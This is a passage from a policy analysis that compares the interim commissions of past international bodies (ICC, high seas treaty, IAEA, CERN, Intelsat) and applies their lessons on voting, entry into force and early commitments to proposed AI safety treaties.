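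American negotiators pressed for precise definitions and strong procedural protections, and got enough of what they wanted to join the consensus on both drafts in June 2000. They also made two proposals for extra protection for the nationals of states outside the treaty. The first was a rule to stop the court from seeking a suspect's surrender if that would make the country holding the suspect break an agreement with the suspect's home state. Other governments accepted a version of this rule, tied to an existing article of the statute. The second was a clause in the court's planned agreement with the United Nations that would have shielded officials of non-party states more broadly. The United States did not obtain this clause, which would have come close to reversing the result at Rome.

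President Clinton signed the Rome Statute on 31 December 2000, the last day it was open for signature. In May 2002 the Bush administration told the United Nations that it did not intend to ratify. Years of full participation had let the United States influence the rules but had not secured its lasting support. That alone does not make the policy of full participation a failure, since the change of position followed a change of government and the concessions left the statute intact.

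This commission worked quickly despite its open membership. It first met in February 1999, and its mandate required it to finish the elements of crimes and the rules of procedure and evidence by 30 June 2000. The chairman reminded delegates of the date at that first session, according to United Nations (1999), and they met the deadline. Having a fixed deadline probably helped, as did working from a statute whose main compromises were already settled.

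The commission then turned to other preparations. Its report in United Nations (2002) lists an expert meeting in The Hague that March and a subcommittee on the host country. The commission failed to agree on a definition of the crime of aggression, and governments did not adopt one until 2010.

### A compromise that ran out: the high seas

The main dispute over the high seas commission, before it was set up, was who would have the right to decide. The European Union wanted the law of the sea model, under which only signatories and parties would decide from the start. Russia wanted equal decision rights for all UN members throughout. The UN General Assembly's *73rd plenary meeting* (2024), the official record of the debate, shows that only Belarus, Congo, Nicaragua and Syria joined Russia in voting for its amendment. The Assembly then adopted the founding resolution by 164 votes to 2. UN Photo's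 *General Assembly Adopts Resolution on Conservation and Sustainable Use* (2024) identifies the two as Russia and Syria.

The resolution gave all eligible states equal decision rights at first and restricted them later. Caribbean governments accepted this but said it should not set a precedent. In August 2024, Russia and Syria again voted against when the Assembly approved the dates of the commission's sessions, according to the United Nations.

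Equal rights in the early period mattered less than they seemed to. Another paragraph of the resolution allowed the commission to decide on its recommendations to the first conference of the parties only at its final meeting, in spring 2026, when the restriction was already in force. States that had not signed could therefore argue over every draft but never vote on the recommendations, which were the commission's main product.

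The change that removed decision rights from non-signatory states also gave them to the European Union. The EU had signed the agreement, but it spoke as an observer during the 2025 sessions because it is an organisation and not a state. After 20 September 2025, the resolution let regional organisations that had signed take part in decisions.

Much of the argument concerned the rules of procedure for the conference of the parties. The United Nations' *Nearing End of Second Session, Preparatory Commission for High-Seas Biodiversity Treaty* (2025) reports one day of this debate in August 2025. Delegates disagreed most fiercely about the bureau. The UN's five regional groups might each fill three places, but small island states and the least developed countries wanted additional seats. Pacific island states proposed 17 vice-presidents, which Japan and China supported. African states suggested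 a bureau of 12 to 15 members. Switzerland warned that separate seats for sub-groups "would open a dangerous Pandora's box".

China also asked the commission to consider that some regional groups have far more members than others. Türkiye replied, in effect, that seats in proportion to membership could weaken the smaller groups. Neither position is obviously fairer, because equal seats for each region give more weight to each state in a small region, while proportional seats let large regions dominate.

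Delegates also disagreed on whether a state that had not paid its dues should lose its vote or its place on the bureau. The United Kingdom and Norway supported penalties. Saudi Arabia wanted to delete them, the Philippines opposed any loss of voting rights, and Iran thought it unfair to keep developing countries off the bureau for arrears. Another disagreement was over who could sign a delegate's credentials, the papers proving that a person speaks for a government. The EU wanted to let ministers and heads of government authorise someone else to issue them, but China and the Pacific islands feared complications.

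The commission had fewer than 30 working days across its three main sessions, too few to finish its work. At the last session, delegates approved draft decisions on eight subjects, including reporting requirements, relations with the United Nations and the method for choosing a headquarters, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The rules of procedure and two other texts went forward with wording still in dispute, which the parties must now negotiate at their first conference, as UNSW's *Financing the high seas* (2026) points out.

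Some unresolved questions will affect how soon the treaty starts to work. The commission could not agree on whether the conference may elect the scientific body at its first meeting, according to an allAfrica article by four ocean policy specialists. If it may not, the body might not exist until the second conference. Delegates recommended a 35-member committee to write the rules of a special fund for developing countries, but those rules also have to wait for the second conference, and the specialists expect the fund to take at least two years to start.

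### Who loses a vote at the first conference

At the meeting of the parties in January 2027, only parties will be able to take decisions or nominate experts to the subsidiary bodies. When allAfrica published its figures, the agreement had 145 signatories and 104 parties. If no other state joins in time, at least 41 signatories will lose the decision-making rights they had in the commission.

The change affects Africa heavily. Until September 2025 all 54 African states could take part in the commission's decisions on equal terms, but 32 of them have not yet joined the agreement, and the other 22 make up about 21% of its 104 parties. A new party's membership takes effect 30 days after it deposits its instrument, so a government has to deposit by 12 December 2026 to vote from the start of the conference. Otherwise it can only observe while the parties settle rules on money, data and reporting.

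The numbers matter because the conference can vote when consensus fails. A two-thirds majority in a secret ballot can choose where the secretariat is based, and a three-quarters majority can adopt rules on sharing the benefits of marine genetic resources. If every party voted, the current 22 African parties alone could not block either decision. If six more African states joined and nobody else did, the group would have 28 of 110 votes, just enough to block a three-quarters majority. To block a two-thirds majority, the group would need 20 more members than it has now, which would give it 42 of 124 votes.

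These thresholds help a group only if its members vote together, which is hard to enforce when the ballot is secret. Small delegations also cannot attend every parallel negotiation. The commission had tried to reduce this problem by allowing a voluntary fund, under the UN General Assembly draft, to pay travel and daily expenses for one delegate per developing country at each meeting. But the fund depended on donations, and a single delegate still could not attend negotiations held at the same time.

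A similar change occurred when the International Criminal Court's assembly replaced its preparatory commission in September 2002. The United States had been a full member of the commission, but as a non-party it could at most observe the assembly. The test ban treaty would work differently because it cannot enter into force until all 44 listed states have ratified it. All of those states, including every nuclear power, would therefore have a vote at the first conference. Only signatories outside the list that had not ratified would lose their vote.

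A good argument for this loss of rights is that parties have accepted the treaty's duties, so they have a stronger claim to decide how it works than governments that may never do so. But the interim commission may already have spent years on the main documents with a different set of voters. The parties can then adopt those documents unchanged, which means non-parties have shaped rules that will not bind them, or reopen them and waste part of the preparatory work. The high seas conference will have to reopen some of that work in any case.

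### Participation, speed and later ratification

Open membership brought in most governments, but requiring states to sign first had uneven effects. On the first day, 119 states became eligible to take decisions in the law of the sea commission, but three of the states most able to mine the seabed did not sign. The test ban commission included the nuclear powers that had signed but had no authority over those that had not. Allowing opponents to be full members brought the United States into the criminal court's preparations, although it had also taken part in the earlier negotiations and might have sought influence even under a narrower membership rule.

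It is harder to connect membership with how quickly a treaty entered into force. Three of the treaties needed 60 ratifications each, which makes their dates easier to compare. The law of the sea convention took about twelve and a half years from adoption to entry into force, the Rome Statute almost four and the high seas agreement about two and a half. Of the three, only the law of the sea convention had a commission that gave votes only to signatories from the beginning, but that does not show that the restriction caused the delay. The seabed rules were the main obstacle for industrial states, which began to join in numbers only after the 1994 agreement changed those rules.

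Factors other than openness also affected the commissions' pace. The criminal court commission included opponents and finished its two most urgent texts in about 16 months. The high seas commission also included nearly everyone and left its rules of procedure unfinished, but it met for far fewer days and had no comparable deadline for a small set of priority texts. An AI commission could therefore admit many states without expecting indefinite talks, provided its founding text ranked the tasks and set deadlines for the first ones.

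The pioneer scheme is the best test of whether early privileges lead to ratification, because the privilege depended on ratifying. None of the first four certifying states had ratified the convention when it entered into force in November 1994. India joined in 1995, France and Japan in 1996, and Russia in 1997. The approaching need to secure their sites may have encouraged them. The dates also fit two other explanations. The seabed regime had just been revised, and a convention in force gave these states other reasons to join, such as a role in its institutions.

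Signatures to the high seas agreement rose from 140 in late August 2025 to 145 when the list closed on 20 September. The last five governments may have signed to keep their decision rights in the commission, or because nobody could sign after that date, and the two incentives cannot be separated. Over the same weeks, ratifications rose from 54 to the required 60, which was reached on 19 September (BIMCO, *“High seas” Agreement to enter into force in January 2026*, 2025). The commission's cut-off does not explain that increase, because a state that had already signed would keep its vote without ratifying.

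The deadline of 12 December 2026 is a clearer incentive, because a government that misses it will not have a vote when the conference opens. Even if many governments ratify shortly before that date, the deadline may not be the reason, since some parliaments will have been working on the agreement for years.

The most likely lesson for an AI treaty is that a vote in the interim body can persuade governments to sign but gives them little reason to ratify. A country with leading AI developers would care more about whether the treaty's limits and inspections were acceptable, just as the industrial states cared about the seabed rules. If it signed but then hesitated to ratify, provisional membership could keep it involved for a fixed period, provided it paid its share and applied the agreed parts of the treaty. The seabed authority's experience suggests setting the end date before anyone knows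 which governments will ask for more time.

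## What happened where a few states controlled the interim body?

The commissions for the test ban, the seabed, the criminal court and the high seas let in nearly every government that wanted to take part. Other organisations began with a much smaller group in charge. Eighteen states prepared the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and about a dozen European governments planned the physics laboratory CERN. One American company held most of the votes on the committee that ran the satellite organisation Intelsat in its first years.

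### The atomic energy commission, 1956–1957

Twelve governments met in Washington in early 1956 to draft the IAEA's statute. According to minutes of the US Atomic Energy Commission published by ICAAD, they agreed on a text except for who would sit on the Board of Governors, which would run the agency, and how to select them. A draft of 18 April, held by the National Security Archive (1956), already had an annex on a preparatory commission.

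The final text of the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) gave seats on the Preparatory Commission to the 12 drafting states: Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The conference that approved the statute chose six more, which the commission's *Report of the Preparatory Commission of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) lists as Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan and Peru. The drafting states therefore held two-thirds of the seats, but they included both superpowers and were unlikely to vote as a bloc. The statute's annex set no voting rule and let the commission write its own.

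Most of the commission's tasks were ordinary preparation. Its unusual power was to fill many of the seats on the first Board itself:

- five for the members most advanced in atomic technology, including the production of source materials such as uranium
- one for the most advanced member in each of eight world regions that those five did not cover
- two for members from a list of four other producers of source materials: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal
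- one for a supplier of technical assistance.

The General Conference, in which every member of the agency had one vote, elected ten more governors. The number of regional seats depended on which five countries came first. The obvious candidates were Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, which the statute named in its clause on entry into force. They covered North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe, leaving five regions that each needed a seat. If these were the five, the commission chose 13 of the 23 governors. Those 13 could pass an ordinary decision if they voted together, but they could not set the size of the budget, which needed a two-thirds majority.

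The statute gave no formula for measuring which countries were most advanced, so the commission's members had to decide this even though they were the leading candidates. All five of the countries likely to be chosen sat on the commission. Three of the four countries eligible for the two producers' seats were also members, which guaranteed at least one of those seats to a commission member. Egypt, one of the six commission members chosen by the conference, also had a place on the first Board.

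The drafters also made this advantage renewable. Designated governors served for one year, and the outgoing Board then designated their successors. Most elected governors and those in the producers' and technical assistance seats could not serve consecutive terms, but a country designated for being technically advanced could return every year. The agency still selects some governors this way, although governments have since enlarged the Board. A similar rule for AI would favor today's leading countries and let them judge whether others had caught up.

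The leading powers also controlled when the treaty took effect. It needed 18 ratifications, including three from the five countries named above. Nineteen states had ratified by 16 July 1957, but the Soviet Union was the only one of the five to have done so. The other four deposited their ratifications on 29 July, and the treaty entered into force that day, nine months after it opened for signature.

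The commission had nearly finished its work by then. The IAEA's *List of Main Documents Prepared by the Preparatory Commission* (1957), dated 19 July, includes draft financial and staff regulations and a recommended agreement with the United Nations. Only seven of the commission's 18 members had ratified the statute by that date, and none had ratified it in the commission's first five months.

The commission unanimously recommended that the agency start by helping countries that wanted to plan research or use radioisotopes (radioactive materials used in medicine, farming and industry), and leave larger operations until it had planned them carefully. The commission could cover its costs with a UN loan, which the agency would repay, so it did not depend on one rich member.

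Its membership did not settle every complaint about inequality. When India ratified, it warned that if the agency inspected only the states that needed its help, smaller countries would be subject to safeguards "while the Great Powers are above them". India had a seat on the commission and was a likely candidate for the Board, so it was objecting more to the rules it would have to follow than to its own place in the organisation.

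### CERN: equal votes in a small club, 1952–1954

Under the United Nations' *Agreement constituting a Council of Representatives of European States* (1952), a state could join CERN's interim council if it had attended a December 1951 conference on the laboratory and contributed money or something useful. Other European states also had to contribute, share scientific information and staff, and get the council's approval. UNESCO, the UN agency that sponsored the conference, had invited all its European members, but none of the Eastern European countries responded.

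Each council member had one vote, whatever it paid. West Germany promised $35,000, while Norway promised at most $5,000 and Denmark offered the use of a physics institute in Copenhagen. The agreement left the council to set the majority needed for decisions in its own rules. States that had signed but not yet ratified could take part in all the council's work. The agreement entered into force on 2 May 1952, eleven weeks after signature, once five states had accepted it and their contributions reached $100,000.

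The fullest account of what followed is Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961). Kowarski directed one of the council's study groups, so he knew the work well but had reason to present it as a success. He writes that the council settled most of the laboratory's main features before the permanent organisation existed. It chose two particle accelerators, one conventional enough to build quickly and one meant to be among the largest in the world. It also prepared the permanent convention and discussed a seven-year budget that rose from 120 to 130 million Swiss francs.

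Four places competed for the site: Geneva, Copenhagen, Arnhem in the Netherlands, and Longjumeau near Paris. The council's staff sent the same questionnaire to the authorities in each place and compared the answers. The council chose Geneva at a session in Amsterdam in October 1952, almost two years before the convention took effect. Theoretical work stayed in Copenhagen, where it was expected to remain for three years, which gave one of the losing candidates a share of the project. Over 70% of voters in Geneva later approved the laboratory in a referendum.

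The United Kingdom had more influence than its formal rights suggested. It gave the council money but remained an observer throughout. A senior British official, Sir Ben Lockspeiser, still took a leading part in discussions of the draft convention and of how to divide the costs, and then chaired the council's finance committee. The United Kingdom was among the 12 states at the conference that approved the convention in July 1953, according to Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal database. An observer can apparently get most of what a member gets if the project badly needs its money or expertise.

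After states signed the convention, the council did much more than plan, although Kowarski admits that legally it was still supervising scattered design groups. It opened a temporary laboratory in Geneva, and scientists left secure jobs relying on a "moral commitment". Workers began major excavation at the site on 17 May 1954, more than four months before the convention took effect on 29 September. By then the council employed 120 people and had spent about 3.7 million francs, less than 3% of the planned seven-year budget.

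If too few states had ratified, most of that effort would have been wasted. Little money was at risk, but the commitments that depended on it were much larger, because a permanent organisation was unlikely to abandon a site already under construction. The council also nominated the laboratory's senior staff and drew most of the division directors from people already working for the council.

The interim agreement did limit how long this could continue. It ran for 18 months, and an extension required a supplementary agreement that bound only the states that accepted it. Members who disliked the council's direction could therefore leave when the first term ended in November 1953. The agreement handled the final transfer less well. When the convention took effect, the new organisation owned everything, but its council did not meet for eight days, and the secretary general was solely responsible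 until then.

### Intelsat: votes in proportion to investment, 1964–1973

Intelsat's founders needed far more money and wanted satellites in orbit almost immediately. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) set out their terms. It opened for signature on 20 August 1964 and entered into force the same day because it needed only two governments. The founders planned to put a satellite into high orbit in 1965 and reach basic global coverage in late 1967, at an estimated cost of $200 million.

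Each government either invested directly or named a telecommunications company to invest for it. Each investor had a quota, a percentage that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Investors with a quota of at least 1.5% got a seat on the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, and smaller investors could combine their quotas to reach that level. The American investor was the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a privately owned company that began in February 1963 under a US law, according to COMSAT (1978). Accounts of Intelsat usually put COMSAT's initial quota at about 61%.

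The committee tried to decide ordinary questions unanimously and, if it could not, decided by a majority of votes cast. COMSAT could therefore win a vote alone if other members with at least 8.5 votes attended to make a quorum. A stricter rule applied to fourteen subjects, including budgets, the type of satellite, launches, large contracts and the committee's rules of procedure. Decisions on these needed supporters whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's vote by at least 12.5.

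With COMSAT at 61 votes, such a decision needed 73.5. The other members together had 39, so they could pass nothing without COMSAT. COMSAT needed 12.5 of their votes, so blocking it took more than 26.5. For urgent decisions needed for the first satellites and for global coverage, COMSAT needed only 8.5 of their votes if the committee had not decided after 60 days, and blocking it then took more than 30.5.

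The agreement also protected COMSAT's position as membership grew. When new members received quotas, everyone else's shrank in proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas could not total more than 17%. New members alone therefore could not reduce COMSAT's share below about 50.6%.

| | COMSAT at 61% | COMSAT at 50.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Votes held by everyone else | 39 | 49.4 |
| Votes COMSAT needed from others on major questions | 12.5, or 32% of theirs | 12.5, or 25% of theirs |
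| Votes others needed to block COMSAT | More than 26.5 | More than 36.9 |
| Votes COMSAT needed from others under the 60-day rule | 8.5, or 22% of theirs | 8.5, or 17% of theirs |
| Could the others pass a major decision without COMSAT? | No | No |

As the table shows, the fixed margin meant that COMSAT needed a smaller fraction of the other votes as new members joined, even though its own share fell. It would have lost its veto on major questions only if its share had dropped to 43.75% or less, and the 17% limit prevented that.

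COMSAT also managed the system. It recommended satellite designs, prepared budgets, assessed bids and normally selected the contractors, although the committee had to approve contracts above $500,000. When bids were comparable, the agreement favoured spreading contracts among members roughly in proportion to their quotas, which would still send most of the work to the United States. The committee also had to honour contracts that COMSAT had signed before the agreement existed.

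The agreement gave governments that were slow to approve it only a brief role. They could send an observer for nine months after it opened for signature, or become full participants by applying it provisionally. If a government did neither and failed to approve the agreement within the nine months, its signature lapsed. Uruguay lost its place because it did not complete the second, commercial agreement in time. The test ban commission, by contrast, has for three decades let signatories vote without ratifying.

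### How Intelsat's members renegotiated the votes

The founders expected disagreement over these terms. The 1964 agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the report had to reflect "all shades of opinion". It also had to consider whether to keep the existing system or set up an organisation with a general conference and an international staff. The permanent arrangements had to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, give every party a chance to help determine general policy, and protect the money already invested.

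Delegates met in February 1969. *Assorted Documents* (1969) lists statements by Malaysia, Switzerland, Austria, France, Indonesia and the Soviet Union, which attended only as an observer. American position papers listed in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers* cover purchasing, inventions, benefits for developing countries and the joint position of CETS, a conference of European governments on satellite communications. The negotiators' changes suggest that other members objected most to one company holding a permanent majority while also managing the system, and to the lack of a forum in which every government had a vote.

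The permanent agreement, published by INTELSAT (1971), dealt with both complaints. It created an Assembly of Parties for governments and a Meeting of Signatories for investors, and gave each member one vote in both. A Board of Governors still ran the satellites, with votes based on investment, but each member's investment now depended on how much it used the system. A group of at least five small investors from one region could also have a governor, however little they had invested, with at most five such seats on the board.

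No governor could cast more than 40% of the Board's votes. If a member's share was higher, the other governors divided the excess equally. A substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors supported it, with two-thirds of the weighted votes between them
- all but three governors supported it, whatever their weighted votes.

The United States lost its unilateral veto but kept more influence than any other member. A governor with 40% of the votes could block the weighted route, because the others had only 60%, less than the two-thirds required. But on a Board of 20, 17 governors could then pass the decision by number, so the largest member needed three allies to be sure of blocking it. To pass its own proposals, it needed at least three other governors with another 26.7% of the votes.

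The equal-vote bodies had limited powers. The Assembly could amend the treaty and confirm the director general, but on general policy it mostly made recommendations. The Board controlled budgets, satellite design and purchasing. Members had gained a larger say in the organisation, but the states that used it most kept daily control.

The 1964 interim agreement aimed for a permanent system by January 1970, but the agreement that replaced it opened for signature in August 1971 and entered into force in 1973. The interim agreement stayed in force until then, so COMSAT kept its majority during the delay. The new executive staff then had up to six more years to take its permanent form.

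### Speed, money and later members

The small bodies started quickly, though their timelines aren't directly comparable. The IAEA commission had nine months to prepare the agency, and CERN's convention took effect 31 months after the interim agreement opened for signature. Intelsat took more than eight years to adopt its permanent arrangements, but it already had the power to operate, so it could begin building on the first day while its members negotiated.

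Money explains more of the difference in voting rules than size does. The IAEA commission mainly needed offices and staff, and CERN's council spent little until its members had agreed on a convention, so equal votes were workable in both. Intelsat needed large investments in a commercial system, and a 61% share of $200 million would be $122 million. COMSAT had good reason to demand control of the spending, but that does not explain why it also needed a limit on newcomers' shares that preserved its majority. Even if such unequal votes helped to raise the money, that does not settle whether they were unjust.

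Many countries joined Intelsat despite its unequal votes. The UK Parliament's treaty record, *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II* (1964), lists more than 30 parties to Intelsat's commercial agreement, including Algeria, Barbados, Cameroon and Ghana. These countries could gain useful telephone links even with a tiny vote. The Soviet Union stayed out, and the network worked without it. An inspection body for advanced AI would have much more trouble without its leading member's main rival, so proposals that borrow Intelsat's voting rules need another way to attract that rival. The IAEA commission included both superpowers, but it gave them one vote each.

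### Which interim choices lasted

Physical choices were the hardest to reverse. CERN's main site is still at Meyrin, outside Geneva, where excavation began in 1954. A state that joined later could argue about the next accelerator but could not realistically ask for a new site. Intelsat's permanent agreement continued the single global system that the interim committee had built, and the 1964 interim agreement had required the permanent one to protect the original investments.

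CERN's long preparation led to a better accelerator because the plans were easier to change before construction began. Its council had first asked for a large machine that would give each particle at least 10 billion electronvolts of energy. During the planning, CERN's engineers adopted a newly invented focusing method and redesigned the machine for 20 to 30 billion.

Voting rules could change too, if the founding text required members to revisit them. Intelsat had a deadline for a report, so COMSAT could not avoid the discussion, and other members could appeal to the principles agreed in 1964. The IAEA's statute set no comparable deadline for its designated seats, and each Board chose many of the next Board's members. This contrast suggests that an interim AI body should have a fixed date for renegotiating votes, and that the largest member's extra votes should expire if the talks run late.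 Intelsat had a fixed date but no such expiry, which may have weakened the pressure on the United States to settle.

These cases cannot show how much of the persistence was harmful. Members may have kept Geneva because it was a good site, and the countries with the most nuclear technology in 1957 would probably have won influential seats under other rules. Evidence of harmful lock-in would be a choice that most later members wanted to reverse but found too difficult to reverse. COMSAT's majority is the closest example. The other members did reduce it, but only after several years and with large concessions to the biggest users.

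### The interim bodies that failed

All three bodies led to organisations that lasted, which is partly why their records are easy to find. An interim body whose treaty collapsed may leave only a few files, and historians have less reason to study it. These three successes therefore don't show how often control by a few states works. Kowarski found no other head start like CERN's, either among earlier scientific organisations or among the large European projects that followed.

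The best-known failure is the interim commission for the International Trade Organization. Governments created it at a conference in Havana in 1948 to prepare for the new organisation, but the organisation's charter never entered into force, chiefly because the United States did not ratify it. The commission's secretariat instead served the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a narrower trade pact that governments were already applying provisionally. *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) records that GATT gave each participating government one vote and normally decided by a majority of votes cast.

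The trade commission's history shows that an interim body can survive the failure of its own treaty if another arrangement needs its staff, and that the most powerful state can help design an organisation and then fail to join it. But the commission drew its members from the whole Havana conference, so we still lack an example of a small group that failed. CERN would be that example if enough parliaments had rejected its convention in 1954, and the excavation already begun at Meyrin would be an argument against starting work before a treaty enters into force.

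## What do proposals for AI testing and oversight bodies say about the interim period?

AI treaty drafts mostly describe what happens once the treaty is in force, including limits on training, access for inspectors and the creation of permanent organs. They contain almost nothing about the period before that. A reader has to infer who would decide in the interim from the organs a draft creates, its condition for entry into force and the tasks that somebody must finish early.

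Four drafts are detailed enough to check for provisions on the interim period. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems whose development takes more than a set amount of computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional" treaty, under which governments must pause a model's development if public testing institutes judge its risk unacceptable.

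The other two drafts would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It shares much of the book draft's wording but distributes power very differently.

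| Draft | Permanent organs | How they decide | Condition for entry into force | What begins earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Yearly conference of the parties; an agency that the parties negotiate later | Not stated | Two ratifications, then 60 days | Nothing |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Network of national AI safety institutes; possibly an international inspectorate | Not stated | Not stated, though the United States and China must be parties | No treaty duty; some institutes already test models |
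| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Conference of all parties; 15-member Executive Council; Technical Secretariat | One vote each; the council mostly by majority | Not stated | Nothing |
| MIRI agreement | Executive Council, at first the United States and China; Coalition Technical Body | Consensus in the council; each member can veto the technical body | Not stated | No treaty duty; an appendix sketches US–Chinese steps |

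### One text, two councils

The book draft resembles an ordinary international organisation. All parties sit in the conference, which sets policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the council's 15 members from different regions. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which have no veto here. If all 15 members vote, eight can approve a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) and ten can appoint or remove the Director-General. The ten elected members could therefore do either without the permanent members' support, and votes against by the United States and China alone would not be enough to block either decision.

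In the MIRI agreement, those two countries are the council's only members at first. They appoint the Director-General, approve inspections and set the budget, and each can block any of these decisions. Other parties cannot vote, block decisions or help choose officers, but they may propose amendments, and the council can invite some of them to join its debates and see sensitive information. Only the council's members pay for the regular budget.

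The book draft and the MIRI agreement both ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs) and regulate runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Under the book draft, a government reports a run in that range to the new agency, and the run can go ahead if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days. Under the MIRI agreement, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, even if the laboratory is in a third country such as Brazil or India.

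The drafts have almost identical rules for testing models. The organisation's officials run the tests, at its facilities or in monitored data centres. Governments may receive a summary, but they get access to models from other countries only if the owner agrees. The organisation uses the results to help decide whether to change the training limits. Whoever appoints the first Director-General therefore has a large say in who tests the models and what counts as a worrying result.

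The MIRI commentary gives two reasons for the small council. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement would work without them, and an agreement is easier to adapt if fewer governments have to approve each change. The commentary also compares the council to the IAEA board, which oversees nuclear inspections. That precedent is weak because the first IAEA board was far larger and the agency's full membership elected part of it. The commentary's other precedents, the missile and nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, fit better because each side checked the other directly, but those treaties mainly restricted the two countries that ran them.

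### Work that comes due too early

The final articles of both superintelligence drafts cover amendment, withdrawal and duration but set no condition for entry into force, so by default every negotiating state would have to consent. This might cause little delay if only the United States and China had negotiated the agreement. If 60 governments had negotiated it, any one of them could delay its entry into force, as can any of the 44 states listed in the nuclear test ban treaty by not ratifying that treaty.

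Miotti's treaty avoids that problem by requiring only two ratifications, from any states. Two countries with no advanced AI developers could bring it into force, though it would bind only them. A rule like the IAEA's, which required some ratifications to come from named powers, would prevent this.

Miotti also postpones the inspectorate. The parties promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency, and to negotiate a protocol that would admit independent evaluators. Meanwhile, they must report their large concentrations of AI hardware to "relevant international authorities", which may not yet exist. The work that a preparatory commission would normally do before entry into force would thus happen afterwards. At least the ban would already apply, and only states bound by it would design the agency. But for an unknown period, nobody would be able to check whether they were obeying it.

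The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty largely avoided this difficulty because, as the draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies notes, the IAEA was more than a decade old when states assigned it inspections under that treaty. No comparable body exists for AI, so the draft has to create one.

Both superintelligence drafts give governments 120 days from entry into force to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, move it to a declared facility and submit a register. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in total, so the rule would reach well beyond the largest data centres. The new organisation would have to monitor the moves and receive the registers during the same four months. The nuclear test ban commission took 118 days from its creation to open its secretariat. Without an interim body that had already hired inspectors, the parties would probably miss the deadline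 or meet it without proper checks.

The book draft also leaves the council without a quorum at the start. A quorum is two-thirds of the council's members, but only the conference of the parties can elect the ten regional members. Until the first election, the council would consist of the five permanent members of the Security Council, half the number required, so it could not appoint a Director-General. An annex could name temporary members, or an interim body could choose part of the first council, as the IAEA's interim body did with its board.

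Delay would also weaken the treaty's limits on training computation. According to an estimate in the MIRI agreement, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to a third each year. If an AI treaty took as long to enter into force as the high seas agreement, almost 31 months, a model trained at the limit on the day the treaty took effect would be as capable as one that needed about 17 times the limit when governments adopted the text. Two researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want regulators to revise such thresholds every couple of months. Under the MIRI agreement, the Director-General can change them immediately in an emergency, for 30 days, but there is no Director-General until the treaty is in force.

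Developers would also have a reason to hurry. Both superintelligence drafts let people keep using models that predate the treaty and restrict only further training of them. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were above the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. A government that expected to be bound next year could allow its companies to finish larger models this year and keep them. If any of those models were dangerous to run, a ban on training would come too late, and inspectors would need more intrusive powers over how people used them. The main signatories could best prevent this by applying the training limits provisionally from signature, but none of the four drafts provides for that.

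Some older proposals would give an interim body even more to prepare. Scholefield and colleagues describe several plans in which only a joint international laboratory could train the most powerful models. One plan sets the threshold at 10^23 operations and another at 10^24. Somebody would have to choose the site, buy the chips, hire the researchers and decide who could see the models. CERN's history suggests that the choices of site and chips would be nearly permanent. Scholefield and colleagues' own treaty makes no exception for such a laboratory, so its interim body would not have to make those decisions.

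### An interim period run by two governments

An appendix to the MIRI agreement comes closest to a plan for the years before the treaty. It imagines six stages. The last two, preparing for superintelligence and then building it safely, come after the agreement takes effect. The first four are:

- The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification, and hold first talks with other governments.
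- The two exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, without revealing the models' weights or algorithms, and warn each other before large training runs. Other countries begin to disclose their data centres and large models voluntarily.
- Washington and Beijing lead negotiations on binding limits and test methods of verifying how chips are used.
- The full agreement takes effect, with its council and technical body.

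The proposal includes no preparatory commission at any stage, but the two governments would do much of what a commission does. Their reporting system would become the template for other countries, and their tests would shape the treaty's procedures. A country that joined the negotiations at the third stage could still dispute those procedures, but the two largest AI powers would already have tried and accepted them, and the newcomer would have no comparable evidence of its own.

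The appendix calls this path hypothetical and says it is not a recommendation, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team refers to its "recommended rollout phases" in an essay on countries that stay outside the agreement. The plan has a practical advantage over a formal commission, because two heads of government could start the first stage with a declaration and wouldn't need a founding resolution, a host country or a scale of dues. Another appendix suggests that intelligence agencies should also work out where other countries keep their chips before the agreement enters into force, which governments could do without anyone else's permission.

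### The case for starting with the frontier states

The best argument for letting the states with frontier developers decide first is that they control the AI development the treaty is meant to restrain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The treaty could not work if the interim body designed tests that the US or Chinese government found unacceptable.

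Cost is a second argument. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects monitoring to be most expensive at the beginning, when few countries share the cost and many remain outside. Small countries have the most reason to hesitate, since the cost is high relative to their economies and they have less capacity to gather intelligence. If the founders pay for the early work, other countries can join more cheaply. The same reasoning supported the American position in Intelsat.

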